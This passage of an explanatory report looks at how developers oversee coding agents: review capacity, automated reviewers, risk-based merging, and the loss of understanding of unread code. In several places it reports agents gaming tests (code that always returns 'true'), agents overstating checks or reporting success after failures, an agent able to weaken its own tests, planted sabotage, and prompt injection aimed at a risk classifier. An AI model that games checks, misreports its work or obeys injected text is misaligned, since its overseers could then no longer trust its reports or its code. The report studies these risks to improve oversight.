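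Automated advice can also improve human checking. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students wrote prescriptions with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. Correct alerts reduced the number of prescribing errors they missed by 38 to 47%, and incorrect alerts increased it by 25 to 33%. So an agent's summary is likely to help a reviewer when it is accurate and mislead them when it isn't.

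None of these experiments involved developers. They make the testers' poor results less surprising but don't show which mechanism caused them. Some testers may have learned that clicking "approve" was the quickest way to continue.

### How fast people can inspect code

Reading code is much faster than checking it. Long and colleagues cite estimates that focused people read 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, or 1,200 to 2,400 an hour, while an agent writes 140 to 200 a minute. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes a study of 2,500 reviews, covering 3.2 million lines of code, that ended in 2006 at the technology company Cisco. It recommends reviewing no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, in portions of 200 to 400 lines, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code.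 Smart Bear, whose review software Cisco was using, did the analysis.

Even slow code reviews can miss a large share of defects. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. Review speed affected the results even after they allowed for differences in developers' ability.

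*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites Russell's 1991 measurements of what happens when inspectors hurry. The third column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Lines inspected per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Inspectors who worked five times as fast as others found about as many errors per hour but missed far more in each file. This may be why hurrying feels productive. At Cisco, reviewers likewise found around 15 defects an hour, except in very small reviews.

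If the same holds for agents' code, the number of mistakes a person catches depends mainly on how many hours they spend reviewing. Ten agents that write ten times as much code as one, at the same quality, also make ten times as many mistakes. A reviewer with the same hours catches about as many as with one agent, so the additional mistakes get through. The evidence is old and comes from code that people wrote. Inspectors may also have gone faster through code with fewer errors, which would make hurrying look more harmful than it is.

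Suppose ten agents each deliver a 400-line change every two hours. Together they produce 2,000 lines an hour, enough to occupy five people who each read 400 lines an hour without a break. A moderator who did nothing but review could keep up with two of the ten agents.

### When changes arrive faster than reviews

If reviewers can't keep up, either the queue grows or the reviews get shorter. Suppose 12 changes arrive every working day and a team reviews eight, so the queue grows by four a day. After five days it would be 20 changes longer, and clearing those 20 would take two and a half days even if no new changes arrived. After four weeks it would be 80 changes longer than at the start, or ten days' work.

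The queue will keep growing until something changes. The team can limit how many pull requests agents may have open, find more time for review, or review all 12 changes in the time it now spends on eight, giving each a third less attention. Somebody has to decide to do either of the first two, but reviews can get shorter without a decision, as each reviewer hurries a little to get through the list.

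### What reviewers did in 2025 and 2026

The workload has also grown in real projects. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger. If both averages apply to the same work, those teams merged about five times as much changed code. Review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%. Bugs may have risen much less than the amount of code because the code was good, or because many bugs had not yet been found. The teams may also have differed from others in ways besides their use of AI.

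It is less clear whether people look at agents' changes less often. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. But much of this is explained by which projects the pull requests were in. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no recorded review. By the paper's counts, a person took part in reviewing 30% of all the agents' pull requests in these projects and 31% of all the people's.

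Agents' and people's pull requests differed more in who reviewed them. Of the reviewed pull requests, 8% of those by agents and 25% of those by people had only human reviewers. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks like "looks good to me" as human review, so the remaining comments aren't proof that people examined the changes carefully.

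Those data end in mid-2025, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects for longer. The share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for changes written by people. This drop may overstate the recovery in oversight, because in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

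Agarwal and colleagues point out that the answer depends on how researchers classify that developer. Independent review looks more common for agents' changes than for people's if the developer counts as a reviewer, but less common if the developer counts as the author. A moderator who reviews their own agents' work is in the same position. They wrote the instructions but not the code, and may overlook the same things when reviewing as they did when planning.

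In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how reviewers change with experience, following 400 people who submitted 11,429 reviews of agents' code over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because more pull requests were waiting. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found that the effect of experience remained after allowing for the date and the size of the change.

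Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload, in which reviewers got used to approving and inspected less. The drop in comments supports this less than it seems to, because reviewers often comment when they have found something wrong, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents were updated during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. Their analysis separates a reviewer's experience from the date, but the two rise together for any one reviewer, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

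After review, the code's outcome varied between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and looked for reversals in the 90 days after each merge.

| Author of the change | Merged | Reversed after merging | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
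| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people in how often projects reversed their merged changes. Overall, 2.9% of agents' changes contained suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's changes waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents, perhaps because Claude Code's changes were much larger.

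These comparisons can't rank today's agents because the versions are more than a year old and developers chose which agent got which task. Kraishan also identified reversals from messages on later changes to the same file, so some of those reversals may have concerned other work. A project reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an analysis tool to examine 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that some had introduced new faults, including severe ones. It concludes that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality.

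Field data can show how often people approve, comment on or reverse agents' work, but not what share of mistakes they catch, because nobody knows how many mistakes there were. Researchers can measure that share by planting faults. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers, most of whom missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

### Four shortcuts

When developers can't inspect everything, they look for something quicker to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four such shortcuts in 17 interviews. They at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky habits or ways of coping, and settled on calling them imperfect but necessary.

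Some developers judge the agent's plan instead of its work. One looked only at the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and did not care how the agent carried it out. This catches a bad approach early, but it assumes that the agent follows the plan, and the agent's final report may not show where it didn't.

Other developers trust the tests. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designers wanted. The reasoning is sound, but the condition is very hard to meet, and agents can pass tests without achieving the goal. Developers who read only the agent's account of the tests also risk being misled by it. In *AgentLens* (2026), 13 of 32 reviews of agents' runs found claims about checks that were overstated or impossible to verify, including reports of success after a check had failed.

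The third shortcut is skimming. One developer reads the names and inputs of all new functions and asks whether each function is necessary. Another checks that no important file is missing and, for large changes, has the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through the program. Skimming can catch mistakes visible in the outline, such as an unnecessary function. It would probably miss agent 7's mistake, because a small function that blocks duplicate emails looks reasonable in an outline.

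Finally, developers defer to the agent in areas they don't know. One developer usually trusted the model on unfamiliar libraries. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Asking two agents is better than asking one, but both models may have learned the same misconception, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Of the four shortcuts, this one seems the most dangerous, because developers rely on the agent most in areas where they are least able to notice its mistakes.

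The shortcuts can also fail together. If an agent misunderstands the task, it may write the misunderstanding into the plan, the tests and the summary. A developer who checks all three will find that they agree and may take this as confirmation.

### The case for reading every line

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who reads and approves every line, and considers anything less extremely problematic in serious software. Other people at the company who decide how to connect their systems to the code rely on this developer to know exactly how it works in meetings. Another interviewee sometimes reviewed agents' changes to existing programs more strictly than a colleague's changes.

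A more general argument for their approach is that plans, tests and summaries describe a program, while the code is what runs on customers' data. If nobody thought of a fault, it won't be in the plan and probably no test will cover it, but it will still be in the code. Somebody who reads agent 7's change slowly will come across a rule that blocks any second refund email within an hour, and may ask why the shop would send two. Reading everything also limits developers to as many agents as they can review.

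*The End of Code Review* (2026), by contrast, argues that human review no longer justifies the 10 to 15% of working hours that developers in large organizations spend on it, because automated reviewers leave people fewer and fewer defects to find. That conclusion seems premature, since the best automated reviewers tested in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) caught only about a third of known defects.

The paper is right, however, that review takes a lot of time. A developer who spends 15% of a 40-hour week on review has six hours, enough for 2,400 lines at 400 an hour. The ten agents in the earlier example produce that much in 72 minutes. Reading every line also doesn't guarantee scrutiny. The developer who shipped a feature in Go had read every line but couldn't judge code in that language.

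A developer with ten agents therefore has to choose which lines to read. The harm a mistake could do is a better guide than the size of the change. In the online shop, even a short change to how customers get refunds deserves a slow reading by somebody who knows the payment system, while a quick look is enough for a long French translation.

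## Handing the checking to tests and other agents

Even developers who read only selected changes have more to read as they add agents, so some teams have stopped reading most of their code. They maintain a system of checks that determines what gets merged, and they read a change only when a check flags it. Time spent on a good test helps with every later change from every agent, whereas reading a change can catch faults only in that change.

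### Teams that merge code nobody has read

The best-known example is OpenAI's repository without human-written code, whose engineers later built Symphony. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the repository's first five months, during which it grew from empty in August 2025 to about a million lines. A team of three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. People may review a pull request but don't have to. The agent that wrote the change reviews it, asks other agents for reviews, and responds to their comments until they all approve. Often it also merges the change.

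The engineers spend their own time on the checks. An agent can start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it in a browser and search its logs. An engineer can therefore require the product to start within 800 milliseconds and leave the measuring to an agent. Linters, programs that examine code without running it, enforce the architecture. Code must fit into fixed layers that may depend on each other in only one direction. When an agent breaks this rule, the linter's error message includes instructions for fixing the code.

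In Lopopolo's project, few checks can block a merge. He argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, waiting does more to hold up the work than correcting mistakes does, and he acknowledges that having so few blocking checks would be irresponsible in a project with less output. His argument also depends on how much harm a mistake does. His product was a trial version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, while the online shop would find a double refund harder to correct.

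*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team at StrongDM, a security software company, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Ordinary tests were inadequate at first because agents found shortcuts, such as code that always returns "true". The team replaced many tests with scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept these scenarios outside the codebase. A language model estimates what share of the runs through the scenarios would satisfy the user.

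The software manages people's permissions in services such as Slack and Jira, so agents also built working imitations of those services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from the services' public documentation, and that the team aimed for full compatibility with the services' popular client libraries. An imitation can still lack behaviour that neither the documentation nor the client libraries cover.

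McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on model use. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, finds the approach far less interesting at that price. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that a team building security infrastructure now treats human review as an obstacle, and argues that existing regulation isn't ready for this.

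Both teams show that a few people can build working software without reading most of its code. Neither Lopopolo nor McCarthy reports how many faults reached users, so their accounts can't show how the software's quality compares with that of reviewed code. Lopopolo also says nobody yet knows whether the architecture of such a project will stay coherent over years.

OpenAI's agents copied poor patterns already in the repository, and at first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their principles into the repository and set background agents to look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study that GitHub cites, found more redundancy and technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) in agents' changes than in people's. Tests rarely catch these problems, because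 duplicated code still works.

Many other teams merge agents' code without a recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and June 2026 in public projects that belonged to organizations or had at least ten GitHub stars. It found no human reviewer on 44.3% of them. These teams may have had strong checks, weak checks or a developer who read the code before opening the pull request.

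### What each check can establish

Agent 7's change stops the shop from sending a second refund email, but the shop still refunds the customer twice.

| Check | What it can establish | Result for agent 7's change |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The program behaves as specified in the cases tested | Passes, unless a test also counts refunds |
| Static analysis (linters and similar tools) | The code contains none of the patterns the tool looks for | Passes |
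| Formal proof | The program has a stated property for every input the proof covers | Passes if the property concerns only emails |
| Review by another agent | That agent found no fault | Fails only if the reviewer asks why there were two emails |
| Comparison of independent solutions | Separate attempts behave alike | Fails if another agent repairs the refunds instead |
| Staged release | The first users had no visible trouble | Probably passes, because the complaints stop |
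| Sampling by people | Roughly how often changes are faulty | Fails only if the sample includes it and the reader sees the mistake |

A formal proof is a computer-checkable mathematical argument that a program has a certain property. It is much stronger than a test because it covers all permitted inputs instead of a dozen examples. But it shows only that the program meets the stated specification. A proof might show that agent 7's code never sends a customer two refund emails for one order within an hour, while the shop still loses money on every cancelled order. Somebody has to think of specifying the property the shop needs, which is that refunds for an order never exceed what the customer paid. The proof also has to assume that the payment company's system works as described. Proof can still save a lot of reading when the specification is much shorter than the program.

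The moderator gives two agents the same task to solve independently, then runs both programs on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or the request was ambiguous, and the moderator learns this without reading any code. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both agents may have made the same mistake.

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the change first, and the team extends it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. Whether this catches a fault depends on how often the fault occurs and whether a person or program notices it. If a fault affects one order in 500 and the first stage covers 100 orders, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. With 1,000 orders, the chance is 86%.

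Some problems appear only in live use. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer service software company Intercom, reports that most of the company's largest outages came from infrastructure, unexpected customer behaviour and other companies' outages, rather than from changes to the product's code. No review before the merge could therefore have prevented them.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

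Review by another agent is the closest substitute for a human reader. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the best reviewers caught about a third of the known defects in 174 past pull requests, each of which had introduced a defect that developers later fixed. The two best systems caught nearly half of the severe defects and about a quarter of the medium ones.

Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that chooses a reviewer because its comments seem sensible could therefore badly overestimate how many defects it will catch. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, is well behind current models, so today's reviewers probably catch more.

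In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked how often AI reviewers raise the problems that human reviewers raise. They turned 234 human review comments on 184 pull requests into tests that failed on the original code and passed once the problem was fixed. Each AI reviewer commented on the same pull requests, and a coding agent then revised the code following that reviewer's comments.

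| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Human-raised problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| At least one of the four | – | 41.5% |

These scores understate what the AI reviewers noticed. In one case, a person wanted a database field to have no length limit. Claude Code pointed out that the limit was too low but suggested raising it instead of removing it, and the test counted this as a failure. The benchmark also takes every problem from a human comment, so people score 100% by design and AI reviewers get no credit for problems that only they found. Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the AI comments and judged 84% useful. People and AI reviewers evidently look for somewhat different things, which is a reason to use both.

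A reviewer can catch more faults by commenting on everything suspicious, but developers may then ignore it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI deliberately gave up some detections to get fewer false alarms. They want comments for which this value is as high as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

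Suppose a correct comment saves the shop's developer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and the trust lost through a false alarm is equivalent to losing another 10. The comment is then worth showing if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the suspected fault concerns refunds and would take eight hours to fix, a 3% chance is enough. The same reviewer should comment more readily on refunds than on page colours, and Trębacz and colleagues let teams adjust this in their instruction files.

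At OpenAI, developers change their code after 52.7% of comments from its AI reviewer. Anthropic's reviewer has several agents search for bugs in parallel, then verifies the findings to remove false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The true rate of false alarms is probably higher, because an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Both companies sell the tools they measured.

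It is harder to find out how AI reviewers affect human review. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. This increase doesn't show that people read the code more carefully. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-reliance a serious risk, since teams might take a clean automated review as a guarantee.

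Over-reliance on an AI reviewer could cancel its benefit. Suppose a person working alone catches half of all faults. If an AI reviewer first catches a third and the person still catches half of the rest, only a third get through. But if the person relaxes and catches only a quarter of the rest, half get through, as many as without the AI reviewer.

### When reviewers miss the same faults

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same faults, they still miss 20%. The benefit of the second reviewer depends on what share it misses of the faults that got past the first. If it misses half of them, the pair misses 10% of all faults.

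The four AI reviewers in the table often missed the same problems. If their misses had been independent, they would together have missed about 31% of the problems (0.679 × 0.752 × 0.769 × 0.799), but they missed 58.5%. This may be partly because the models are similar, but some problems were probably hard for any outsider to raise, such as a preference about design, and some tests accepted only one particular fix. A team that adds a second, third and fourth AI reviewer should expect them to catch far fewer additional problems than they would if their misses were independent. Adding a person may not help much either. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused very few of the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed.

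The overlap could be worse when a model reviews its own work. OpenAI's code reviewer and its coding agent, Codex, use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer different amounts of computation and found that it consistently caught a larger share of known problems in human-written code than in Codex's. Cutting the computation also reduced its performance more on Codex's code. Developers acted on 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on those written by people.

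A model that overlooks its own kinds of mistakes would produce this result, but Codex's remaining faults may also be harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is still similarly effective on both kinds of code. A fairer test would have several models review the same code, including code each had written. That could also reveal self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above better work by others. OpenAI's figures don't measure self-preference, because the reviewer never had to choose between its own code and someone else's.

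A moderator can make reviewers' mistakes less alike by using different models and giving them different information. Agent 7's explanation could mislead any model that reads it, so a reviewer that gets the customer's original complaint and the payment records, but not the explanation, has a better chance of noticing two refunds. Intercom divides each review among agents with separate questions, such as whether the change matches its description and whether it is safe. In a trial on old pull requests, the system flagged a harmless-looking change to one line of text because the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Separate questions let the agents check for more kinds of problems, but their mistakes still aren't independent if they all use the same model.

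### Review by risk

Most teams that let changes merge unread do so only for some changes. In the shop, the routes might look like this:

| Route | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Merges automatically once the checks pass | French wording, page colours, documentation | Mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo |
| One person reads it | Search results, invoice export, order list | Mistakes affect customers, but any developer on the team can judge the code |
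| A specialist reads it | Refunds, passwords, deletion of customer data, the checks themselves | Mistakes are costly or permanent, and judging the code takes special knowledge |

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company uses a language model to label each pull request high or low risk. The repository contains Vercel's website, documentation and sign-up pages. Changes to payments, security and stored data are high risk, while changes to styling, documentation and tests are low risk. The model has to quote lines from the change before it chooses a label, so that it judges the code and not the title. Fixed rules override the label and require a person to approve any change that affects 100 or more files or protected parts of the code.

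Vercel reversed none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that merged without review, and two of the 513 that people reviewed. This suggests that low-risk changes seldom need reversing, whether or not anyone reviews them. It doesn't show that skipping review is safer, because if the true rate was about 0.39% in both groups, there was still a 7% chance of seeing no reversals among 671. The weak point is that the model can mislabel risky changes. It marked 92% of security changes as high risk, so the other 8% could have merged without review unless one of the fixed rules applied.

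The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, which suggests closer reading. But they still approved about 12% of high-risk changes with little apparent scrutiny, the same share as before. The only change that caused an incident during the trial had a high-risk label, and a person had approved it.

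Meta uses a stricter system on a larger scale. According to Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, it has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. An AI-generated change has to pass three stages:

1. **Fixed rules** exclude certain areas, such as open-source code and code subject to financial reporting law.
2. **A risk score** estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in the live system. Depending on the source's record, only the safest 50% or 20% of changes continue. For changes written by people, the default is 5%.
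3. **An AI reviewer** reads the code. It approves only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk.

An approved change then waits for a while so that a person can still reject it. Agents that do a recurring type of task, such as removing unused code, also need a record of no incidents in 60 days and few reversals or human rejections for that type.

Meta reversed the changes in this system a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. However, the system picks changes that look safe. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score's accuracy with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that accuracy, the other 90% would have about a thirteenth of the flagged group's incident rate before any reviewer looked at them. The results are therefore stronger evidence for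 the sorting than for the automated review. Intercom reports reversing 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of those written by people, but people may have been working on harder tasks.

### Sampling changes nobody has read

A team can find out how well its checks work by having people read a random sample of the changes that merged automatically. Suppose 2% of such changes in the shop are faulty. A sample of 50 contains at least one faulty change with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If readers recognize only half of the faults, each sampled change has a 1% chance of revealing one, and the probability of finding at least one in the sample is about 39%.

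| Changes sampled | At least one fault found, perfect reader | At least one fault found, reader who recognizes half | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% | about 8 hours |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% | 50 hours |

Finding no faults in a sample of changes is only weak reassurance. Even if a reviewer who never misses a fault finds none in 50 changes, the true fault rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

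Sampling also removes very few faults. If agents merge 1,000 changes a month and 20 are faulty, a sample of 50 contains one of them on average, and the other 19 stay in the code. The purpose of sampling is to measure how well the checks work, and it scales well because a sample of 50 gives about as precise an estimate of the fault rate for 10,000 changes as for 1,000. The sample has to be random, because a moderator who picks the changes that look suspicious may find more faults but can't estimate how common they are. The shop could sample each kind of change separately, with larger samples for those that could do more harm.

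### Who checks the checks

An agent that can edit a test, a linter rule or the risk classifier's instructions can make its own work pass. Changes to the checks therefore need at least as much scrutiny as changes to the refund code. Stark explains that at the software company Ona, an agent's review is enough for low-risk changes, but the head of product design and engineering has to approve any change to the criteria or the agent's instructions, and any replacement of the model. Meta blocks automatic merging for recurring tasks with "test" in their names, to keep people involved in changes to the testing system. Vercel's low-risk category includes tests, which looks like a gap, because an agent could weaken a test in one pull request and merge faulty code in the next.

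An attacker could also target the classifier by hiding text in a change that instructs the model to label it low risk. Vercel removes invisible characters from the input, never automatically approves changes from unknown contributors, and runs three simulated attacks each time it deploys the system. It acknowledges that no single defence is certain to work.

Teams can test their checks the way they test human reviewers, by planting faults. If a developer breaks the refund code in a copy of the shop and every test still passes, the tests are too weak. *CR-Bench-v2* recommends trying AI reviewers on known defects before relying on them. The team should repeat these trials after changing the model, since the new one may miss different faults.

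People still have to decide what the tests should require, audit the samples and examine the faults that the checks missed. An essay also called *Harness Engineering*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that a good system of checks should direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it. Examining missed faults is a good use of that input because each one reveals a gap in the checks that may let other faults through.

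For agent 7's change, the shop's moderator would ask why each check let it through. The tests counted emails but not refunds, so the moderator would add a refund test. If the change merged automatically, the classifier may have treated it as a change to email wording, so any change that affects refund messages should now go to someone who knows the payment system. The moderator can also have a program compare each day's refunds with that day's cancelled orders. This comparison doesn't depend on any agent's explanation of the fault, and it would catch double refunds from other causes too.

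## Understanding and answering for code one has not read

Suppose the shop's checks work well and its moderator merges most changes without reading them. One Saturday evening, refunds stop working. The dashboard lists every task as completed, and the sessions that produced the refund code ended weeks ago. Somebody has to find the cause, fix it and explain the failure to customers.

Knowing the status of the work means knowing which tasks are running, waiting or finished. Understanding the system means being able to explain how it works, predict the effects of a change and find the cause of a fault. Being responsible for it means having to explain the result, fix what is wrong and accept blame if one was careless.

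A person can have any one of these without the others. The moderator knows the status from the dashboard. A former employee who wrote the original payment code may understand it better than anyone, but does not know what the agents did last week and no longer answers for the code. The shop's owner answers to customers but cannot read code.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the Saturday problem long before coding agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator the rest, which was mostly monitoring and taking over in emergencies.

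Taking over from an automated process requires skills that people keep only by using them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the process may perform like a beginner. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency may not allow that. A takeover also usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

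Bainbridge called the job that automation leaves to operators "very boring but very responsible", and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The first generation of operators could rely on skills they had learned under manual control, but later generations would never have acquired them.

Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Agent 7's change hid the double refunds in much the same way.

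Software faults are in some ways easier to handle than faults in a chemical plant. Code doesn't change while somebody reads it, and a team can often restore yesterday's version, or another agent may find and repair the fault. But a person then has to take over only when both remedies have failed, which leaves that person with the hardest cases. Bainbridge likewise argued that automating the easy parts of an operator's job can make the difficult parts harder.

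### Experiments on understanding and skill

People learn how a program works by writing it, partly by finding out why some of their attempts fail. Several recent experiments tested what happens when AI writes the code instead.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two short tasks using a Python library new to all of them. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 70% of the time.

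The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill that matters most in a takeover. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some participants spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. The four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

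Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their own code much less well (d above 0.80). When all the students then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did not do significantly better, although they started with better code.

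The agent's users were about as good as the others at predicting how a change in the code would affect the page, but worse at recognizing what their code contained and what its parts were for. The six students who let edits through automatically scored 62% on comprehension, compared with 78% for the seven who accepted changes file by file. These groups are small, and the students who accepted changes file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand.

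People also remember code less well when they write it with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those with it. Two days later, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the moderator's situation. 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chat. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's two methods and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

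| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked "errors" that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The last column corresponds to the situation of a developer who has merged code unread. In that condition, participants took about 2.7 times as long to find each error as they did in code they had written themselves, and still missed a third of the errors.

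Using AI saved an average of ten minutes of programming and added half a minute to the search for errors. That is a good tradeoff for a single method, but the experiment can't show whether it holds for a large system. Participants also looked for errors in the same session they produced the code, whereas the shop's moderator has to return to it weeks later.

The evidence isn't unanimous. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. Shen and Tamkin showed that people learned less about a new library with AI, but none of these experiments tested whether experienced developers lose skills they already had, as Bainbridge expected of operators. The experiments also didn't involve a developer supervising many agents for months.

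### Keeping enough understanding

Developers don't need to understand all of their code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026), a review of 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. By this definition, code that nobody can explain creates little debt in a throwaway prototype but a lot in a payment system.

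Practitioners warn that gaps in understanding stay hidden while the tests pass and appear when somebody has to change the code or deal with an incident. One contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. These times are illustrative rather than measured, but they are consistent with errors taking longer to find in unfamiliar code.

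Proposed remedies include merging only code that somebody can explain, rotating responsibility for parts of the system, and regularly programming without AI. Another is to have an agent quiz the developer about a change and block it until the answers are good enough. The quiz takes interaction time, so it makes more sense for changes to refunds than for changes to page colours. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. The shop could plant a fault in a test copy of the refund system and time how long a developer takes to find it without agents.

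*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking to a loss of understanding and of a sense of ownership over the code. It also describes shared team conventions as another way to gain understanding. If all refunds must go through one module, the moderator knows where to start on Saturday evening without having read it. But conventions help people find code more than they help them judge it. Agent 7's change could have followed every convention in the shop, and the double refunds could still have gone unnoticed.

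### Managers don't read all the code either

A common-sense reply is that a developer with 50 agents should not have to do more than the director of a department with 50 programmers. The director hires good people, sets goals, asks questions and looks at results, but reads very little of the code, and nobody considers this irresponsible.

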